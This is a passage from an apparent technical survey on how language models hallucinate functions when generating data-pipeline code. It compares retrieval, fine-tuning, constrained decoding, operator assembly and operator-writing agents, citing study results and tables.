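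The last two rows use an improved search, which the researchers trained to favour examples that call the same functions.

The model made up fewer names and parameters with more retrieved material. Definitions helped less when the prompt already had 20 examples, probably because the examples showed the model most of the names it needed. Definitions also did more to prevent made-up parameters than made-up names, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that a specification matters mainly for its arguments.

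Trained Codex still hallucinated slightly less than GPT-4 with the best retrieval, although more of its programs had syntax errors. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes retrieval in this study as matching training on similarity to the reference programs, with trade-offs in hallucination and syntax errors. The study can't show how much retrieval reduced hallucination overall, because every version of GPT-4 received at least five examples. The comparison with Codex changes both the model and the method.

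In the last row, a search picked the definitions most similar to the request, separately from the examples. Made-up parameters rose by 6.76 points over trained Codex, compared with 1.11 points when the definitions belonged to the functions in the examples. The researchers suspect that too many descriptions confuse the model. Another possible reason is that the prompt no longer defined some of the functions that the model copied from the examples.

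Retrieval should have its greatest advantage with functions that a trained model has never seen. *Plan with Code* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) tested this by removing from the training data every program that used any of ten chosen functions, then comparing the trained model with GPT-4 plus retrieval on 136 requests that needed one of the ten. GPT-4 with retrieval scored 0.07 higher on similarity to the reference programs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rate of made-up function names was 1.98 percentage points lower in the results table (the text says 1.5), but that is fewer than three of the 136 programs, too few to show a real difference.

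Other errors became much more common: made-up parameters rose by 13 points, and programs that did not parse rose by 12 points, or about 17 of the 136. The count of made-up names excludes programs that did not parse, which may also explain part of the small improvement. The researchers attribute the syntax errors to a lack of good examples. After the programs that used the ten functions were removed, the search returned examples that were not very similar to the request, and definitions alone did not teach GPT-4 how to write the code.

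A company that adds a new operator also has no programs that use it at first. An example with a known answer, like the one in the entry for `similarity_dedup`, partly makes up for this.

Microsoft has since replaced retrieval with training in this product, largely for speed. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) report a median response time of 1.3 seconds for a trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 13 seconds for GPT-4 with retrieval. The compiler rejected 2.1% of programs from GPT-4 with five retrieved examples, and 3.9% from a Mistral model trained without any retrieved examples in its prompts. The researchers did not count made-up functions separately, but they say the compiler reliably detects them and rejects the program, so these rates are upper limits on the share of programs that contained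 one.

Adding three retrieved examples to each training prompt lowered Mistral's figure to 1.4%, even with no examples in the test. With three examples in the test as well, the figure was 1.8%, or four more programs in 1,000. So retrieval still helped, but mostly during training. Among the remaining failures, the researchers still found made-up operations and confusion between similar services such as Outlook and Hotmail.

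## Reusing an operator or writing one for the task

ServiceNow's model can only assemble steps from a catalogue, while DataGovAgent's model reads operators from a library as examples and writes a new operator. This difference affects which functions the model can invent, what happens when the library lacks something the task needs, and who maintains the result.

### Four designs, from least freedom to most

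A system that lets the model assemble only existing operators gives it the least freedom. For the near-duplicate task, the model writes no code, just the name of an operator and its settings:

```yaml
- operator: similarity_dedup
  text_column: text
  id_column: id
  threshold: 0.9
```

If the system rejects every name that is not in the library, an invented operator can't get into the pipeline, but an invented column name still can unless the system also checks the settings against the table. If the library had no near-duplicate filter, the task would stop at that step, or the model would fall back on `exact_dedup`. The library's maintainers look after all the code, so the user maintains only a list of steps.

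When a model calls operators from free-form code, a call such as `similarity_dedup(...)` is one line in an ordinary program. The model can get that line right and still load the table with a pandas function that doesn't exist, and nothing prevents it from making up an operator or an argument. A gap in the library is less of an obstacle, because the model can write the missing step itself. The user has to maintain the whole program except for the operators, which the library's maintainers look after.

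With imitation, DataGovAgent's method, the new function can do things that `similarity_dedup` can't, such as keeping the longest description instead of the smallest id. The model is unlikely to invent an operator, since the new code doesn't need to call one, but it can still invent a pandas method in the lines it rewrites. If the library has nothing similar, the model has only poor examples to imitate. The user also ends up with a dozen lines of code that resemble the operator's but are separate from it.

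A model that writes its own code doesn't use the operator library, so gaps in the library don't affect it. However, it can't call the company's private functions, and the user has to maintain all the code. A current model would probably solve the near-duplicate task with a loop and a few sets, which leaves little opportunity to hallucinate functions, but the risk grows with each unfamiliar package a task needs.

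Who maintains the code matters most when someone finds a bug, such as the crash of `similarity_dedup` on blank descriptions. Fixing the operator once fixes every pipeline and program that calls it, while copies that imitate it keep the bug until someone finds and fixes each one. But if the maintainers raise the default threshold, the change also affects every program that doesn't set that argument, whether or not its owner wants it.

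### Assembling pipelines in DataFlow

He, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlow-Harness*, compared assembling pipelines from existing operators with writing scripts. Their July 2026 system uses the DataFlow library, which several of them helped to build. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changes a stored pipeline through typed edits, which are fixed-form commands to add or remove an operator, change a setting, or connect two operators. At each turn the agent receives the current pipeline and the list of available operators. A user can also change the pipeline by hand in a visual editor, and the agent continues from the changed version.

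A program checks each edit before saving it. The pipeline must not loop back on itself, and each operator's output columns must suit the operators that follow. An edit can add only operators from the list, so adding `drop_near_duplicates`, which is not on it, would fail. A direct connection from `pdf_to_table` to `similarity_dedup` would also fail if the first is declared to produce text ids and the second to need whole numbers.

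Like DataFlow's `compile()` function, these checks miss a wrong operator whose columns match, such as `exact_dedup` in place of `similarity_dedup`. They would also accept a threshold of 0.8 or a pipeline that removes near-duplicates before masking swear words. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks show only that the structure is valid.

They tested four set-ups with Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 data-preparation tasks, such as generating question-and-answer pairs or filtering out poor records, and ran each task ten times. In the first, the agent wrote a Python script from the request alone. In the second, it could also read DataFlow's source code, so it could call or imitate the operators. In the other two, the agent could only assemble operators. One of these gave it just the operators, and the other added written procedures that set out the order of work and explain which operators go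 together.

| Set-up | Runs passed, out of 120 | Input tokens | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free script | 110 (91.7%) | 153,584 | $0.950 | 190.7 s |
| Script, with DataFlow's source code | 113 (94.2%) | 185,626 | $0.456 | 115.9 s |
| Assembly from operators alone | 100 (83.3%) | 100,607 | $0.321 | 105.5 s |
| Assembly with written procedures | 112 (93.3%) | 74,958 | $0.261 | 95.5 s |

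A run passed if it finished and its output met the task's criteria, so these are task success rates. He and colleagues list hallucinated dependencies as one of the faults of free scripts, but they did not count them.

Three of the set-ups are within three runs of each other, which gives no reason to think that assembly produces more correct results than free writing, but assembly took less time and money. The agent with the source code read more tokens than the agent without it but cost half as much, probably because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. The researchers note that recomputing the costs would require a breakdown of tokens by type. The cost figures leave out the human work of writing the procedures.

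Almost all the gain from the procedures came from three tasks that generate questions and answers. On these, the agent passed 18 of 30 runs with operators alone and 29 of 30 with the procedures. Without the procedures, it often built a valid pipeline that did the wrong thing, because the operators' descriptions did not explain how to combine operators. On four simple tasks, such as renaming a field, both set-ups passed every run. On two scoring tasks, both passed seven runs in ten, because the output sometimes broke numerical limits even when the pipeline was right. Procedures written by the library's own developers may help less with an unusual request.

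Ready-made plans are another way to supply the same knowledge. *AgenticScholar* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers by combining operators. The system keeps predefined plans for common questions. Only for other questions does a model compose a new plan, which the system then validates and corrects.

Reuse seems to help most when a step is hard to write. He et al. also had the agent extract questions and answers from textbooks, where an answer may be many pages from its question and may depend on a figure.

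| Set-up | Extracted pairs that were correct | Available pairs that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Free script | 62% | 53% |
| Script, with DataFlow's source code | 89% | 80% |
| Assembly from operators alone | 78% | 62% |
| Assembly with written procedures | 97% | 87% |

DataFlow already has operators that recover page layouts and recognise text in images. A model can't easily write those from scratch, but a near-duplicate filter takes a dozen lines. He et al. caution that confirming the result would require repeated runs and a fully specified way of marking the pairs.

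They also trained models on the data from each pipeline. Models trained on data from the assembled pipeline scored slightly higher on average than those trained on data from a freely written script, with 55.7 against 54.5 on eight maths tests and 63.8 against 61.5 on nine mixed tests. Each approach did better on some individual tests, and each comparison used only one pipeline per approach.

The researchers also list as limits that they used one agent and one family of models on a small set of tasks for their own platform, and that they did not measure what checking edits contributes by itself. They did not directly test whether people reuse the stored pipelines or find them easier to maintain than scripts, although reuse and easier maintenance are the main argument for assembling them.

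### Allowing only real names

Typed edits reject a wrong name after the model has written it. Constrained decoding, the guided generation that Béchard and Marquez Ayala mentioned, prevents the model from writing it at all. Before each token, a program rules out all those that can't continue a real name, and the model writes the one with the highest score among the rest:

$$t_{k+1} = \underset{t \,\in\, V_{\text{valid}}}{\arg\max}\; \ell_t$$

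Here $\ell_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $V_{\text{valid}}$ is the set of tokens that some real name allows at this point.

MARIN, a system that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, built with the Chinese company Huawei, finds the valid tokens with a prefix tree. The tree stores names token by token, so that names with the same beginning share a branch. For a library of three operators, it might look like this:

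```text
start
├── similarity ── _dedup
├── exact ── _dedup
└── sort ── _table
```

Suppose the model has to name an operator for the near-duplicate task, and its probabilities for the first token are 0.60 for `drop`, 0.20 for `exact` and 0.15 for `similarity`. Without the tree, it would write `drop` and go on to `drop_near_duplicates`. The tree has no branch for `drop`, so the model writes `exact` instead, and then only `_dedup` can follow. The result is `exact_dedup`, a real operator that leaves record 31 in the table. If the prompt had contained the description of `similarity_dedup`, the model would probably have given `similarity` the highest probability.

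(MARIN's published formula multiplies the scores of forbidden tokens by zero. Scores can be negative, in which case a forbidden token would win, so a working program has to set them to minus infinity.)

MARIN therefore also adds outlines of related files to the prompt, along with the functions that are valid at that point in the code. It is made for completing calls in existing Java projects, where a program can follow the import statements to work out each object's type. In the paper's example, the code has an object called `reaction` and needs to check whether a character will react. A model without help wrote `isReacting()`, and one that received similar code from the project wrote `getReact()`, but neither method exists. MARIN found the real method, `willReact()`.

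MARIN treats a function's parameters more simply. It records only whether the function takes any and allows empty or non-empty brackets accordingly, without checking what goes between them. For a Python operator, a company would also want a tree of argument names.

The researchers tested six open code models on 416 calls from 98 recent Java projects, and two of Huawei's models on 109 calls from its internal projects. The table gives the average share of calls that they counted as hallucinated.

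| Prompt | Calls early in a function | Calls late in a function | Huawei's internal projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 70% | 67% | 85% |
| With similar code from a keyword search | 56% | 55% | 60% |
| MARIN | 17% | 12% | 25% |

Some hallucinations remain even when the model can write only real names, probably because of how they are counted. For every model and method on the public projects, the share of hallucinated calls is slightly larger than the share whose name differs from the original. The count therefore seems to include real functions that were wrong for that place, and most of MARIN's remaining errors are probably of this kind.

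Better prompts reduced hallucinations more than constrained decoding did. With the full project information in the prompt, adding constrained decoding lowered the hallucination rate by about 12 points, which means that the information alone had brought it down to about 29% for early calls and 24% for late ones. The constraint had a larger effect, 16 points for early calls, when the prompt held only the unfinished function. MARIN's constrained decoding added only 0.02 seconds per call on average, while searching for similar code added 0.46 to 0.71 seconds.

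An earlier test on a Huawei project suggests why the constraint is still useful. Four models hallucinated 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. Listing the valid functions in the prompt reduced the rate for the project's own functions only to 44%. All four models were small or old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones would probably use such a list better.

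As with ServiceNow's workflows, constrained decoding suits assembling operators better than writing free Python code. But it makes a gap in the library more dangerous, because if the library had no near-duplicate filter, for example, the tree of allowed names would force the model to name some other operator. An extra entry such as `no_operator_fits` would let the model avoid this.

### Adding an operator that the library lacks

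Some systems write a new operator when they find none that fits a step. DataFlow's own agent, built by Liang and colleagues, first considers whether an existing operator would work with a new prompt template. If not, it writes new code, using similar operators as examples, and debugs the code until it runs. It then runs the whole pipeline on a sample of data in a sandbox.

This order keeps the library small. In the price-list request, translating the remaining products into German needs only a new template for an operator that already sends text to a language model. If the library lacked a near-duplicate filter, that would need new code. Debugging shows only that the new code runs, so it would not catch a filter that removed exact copies but left near-duplicates.

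Liang and colleagues tested the agent on 18 requests that described six known pipelines at three levels of detail. A language model scored how closely each result matched the intended pipeline, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.80 against a written specification and 0.49 against the reference code. For the vaguest requests, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.23, partly because a vague request allows several reasonable pipelines. The judge compared the operators and their order, so the scores don't measure how often the agent was right to write a new operator, or whether the new operators worked.

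*DataEvolver* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding operators to the library during planning. A user supplies raw data and about 20 examples of the desired result. The library starts with 21 general operators, and a language model drafts a plan from them. The model then checks the plan for missing inputs, neighbouring steps that don't fit together, and abilities that no operator provides. If an ability is missing, it generates a request for a new operator, with a name, a description, the inputs and outputs, and a reason for adding it. The system adds the operator to the library and drafts the plan again.

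The starting library has an operator called `deduplicate`, which takes the data and a list of key fields but no similarity threshold. A careful check should therefore lead the model to request a new operator for the company's task, which it might well call `drop_near_duplicates`. That name would be an invented function in finished code, but at the planning stage it is a useful proposal for something to build. The check depends on the model's judgement, so if the model decided that `deduplicate` was good enough, it would request nothing.

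Across four groups of tasks, DataEvolver added ten operators, such as `SplitIntoSteps` and `VerifyFinalAnswer` for maths problems and `PruneSchema`, which cuts a database description down to the relevant tables. Unlike a curated operator such as `similarity_dedup`, an operator in DataEvolver is a specification, and the model writes the code for it when it builds a particular pipeline. The model can invent functions when it writes this code, and a trial run on a small sample exposes only the invented functions that the run calls.

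In ten runs on a set of maths problems, Deng and colleagues found no structural faults in the complete system's pipelines. They found 32 when they removed the stage that repairs plans and adds operators, and 17 when they removed the feedback from trial runs. They counted missing inputs, mismatched steps, disconnected steps and steps in the wrong order, but not invented functions. The system looks for and repairs the same faults they counted, so a low count is partly to be expected. Because they removed plan repair and new operators together, the test can't show how much the new operators contributed.

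### Calling or rewriting

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models reuse code when they can. The study gave agents 75 programming jobs in established Python projects, and each job had five successive requests. From the second request on, a good solution had to call functions the agent had written earlier, which the request listed. Even the best of eight combinations of model and agent software failed to call 13.6% of its own earlier functions and 24.3% of the project's functions.

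The agents often rewrote the functions they did not call. Ma and colleagues counted a rewrite when new code skipped a function but made at least 80% of the calls that the function makes. The share of jobs with at least one rewrite rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth. Pass rates hardly changed, so an ordinary test suite would not have revealed the problem. Each copy has to be repaired separately, and copies can come to behave differently. For example, if two scripts at the company each have their own near-duplicate filter and only one ignores capitalization, they will report different numbers of products.

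Ma and colleagues also varied what one agent, running Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, saw of its earlier work.

| Information in the request | Own functions called | Jobs with a rewrite, average over the five requests | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| Names, arguments and behaviour | 67.8% | 46.7% | 71.9% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 70.7% | 70.2% |

When the agent was given the full code, it mostly rewrote it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the request that described the functions encouraged the agent to reuse them. Still, it suggests that what the prompt says about an operator can affect which design a model chooses. A company that wants the model to call `similarity_dedup` may do better to provide the description, the specification and a sample call than the operator's whole code. If it wants an adapted version, the model needs the code.

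Calling an operator also saves tokens, since one line of code replaces a dozen. In tests by He and colleagues, the agent wrote an average of 891 tokens when it assembled pipelines with the procedures and 2,474 when it wrote free-form scripts.

### Copied flaws and poor fit

Suppose a user wants to keep the longest of several similar descriptions, and the model adapts the code of `similarity_dedup`. That operator sorts by id to keep the one with the smallest id. If the model leaves the sort unchanged, the new function runs and returns a plausible table, but it selects descriptions by id instead of length.

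*Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) presents a test built from 3,683 faults of this kind. In its simplest example, a developer needs to combine two status flags, each stored as one bit of a number, and reuses code that adds them. Adding 1 and 2 correctly gives 3, but adding 1 and 1 gives 2, which is a different flag. The code needs the bitwise "or" operation, which gives 1 in the second case. All four models in the study, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2, kept the addition.

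The best model got 56% of the adaptations right on the first attempt. Pass rates were 15 to 18 points higher when the researchers blanked out the unsuitable parts. The blanks made the task easier by showing the models where to look. But the models also did somewhat better when the same places contained ordinary bugs, which are wrong in any program, instead of unsuitable code. Changing what a piece of code does was the hardest kind of adaptation, and no model passed more than 40% of those tasks.

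The researchers examined 1,250 failures and found that in nearly 60% of them the model had copied the unsuitable code unchanged. The copied tokens had an average probability of 0.98, so a check for low-probability tokens would not have caught these errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may copy unsuitable code less often.

A model that writes its own operator can still copy flaws from its training text. *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a 2025 study of seven older models, found that 44% of the bugs the models wrote in error-prone code were identical to bugs that developers had once made in the same place.

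Calling the operator avoids careless editing, but the operator may not fit the task. `similarity_dedup` has no argument for keeping the longest description, so the model must write that step itself or return the wrong records. If the model can only assemble existing operators, the maintainers have to add an argument or a new operator to get the right records.

### When the library fills up

Each new operator fills a gap, but it also adds an entry that the search can confuse with others. The evidence on library growth comes from agents that write their own skills, not from libraries of checked code.

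*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that started with five skills. It had 41 after learning from a set of general questions, and 235 after a set of expert questions from eight academic fields. Much of this growth was useful because the new skills covered new subjects. In *SkillZip* (2026), however, skills grew to about five times their original length over five rounds of revision because agents kept adding repeated rules, overlapping procedures and narrow exceptions. Each addition may have helped at the time, but nobody consolidated them, so agents had to process the extra text every time they used the skill.

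Adding entries to a library doesn't reliably improve results. In a test on spreadsheet tasks in *Selm* (2026), a library of five skills gave 17.5% accuracy, and adding five more left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two skills and marked down four that had performed badly. Those changes happened together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

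*SCAFFOLD* (2026), a system for agents that use websites, judges a library $L$ by adding up two lengths, measured in tokens:

$$F(L) = \sum_{\sigma \in L} |\sigma| \;+\; \sum_{\zeta} \min\, |\text{parse}(\zeta \mid L)|$$

The first sum is the length of all the skills $\sigma$. The second is the length of the shortest programs that could reproduce each past success $\zeta$ using those skills. A lower total is better. Suppose the company has two 200-token filters that differ only in which record they keep, and could replace them with one 230-token filter that has a `keep` argument. The first sum falls by 170. If 20 past pipelines each need three more tokens to set the argument, the second sum rises by 60, so merging the filters lowers the total by 110. With 100 such pipelines, the second sum would rise by 300 and keeping both filters would give the lower total, although a maintainer might still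 prefer to have only one filter to repair.

SCAFFOLD also removes skills that were not used in any recent success, unless another skill calls them. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), an agent that runs research experiments deletes a skill after five rounds in a row without using it, and merges a new skill into an existing one if their vectors are close enough.

Both rules would be risky for a company's operators. An operator that prepares the yearly accounts would be deleted long before anyone needed it again. Merging by vectors could combine `exact_dedup` and `similarity_dedup` because their descriptions are close in meaning, and any program that relied on one of them might then remove the wrong records. Software can suggest merges, but a maintainer should approve them only after the merged operator has passed the known-answer tests of both originals.
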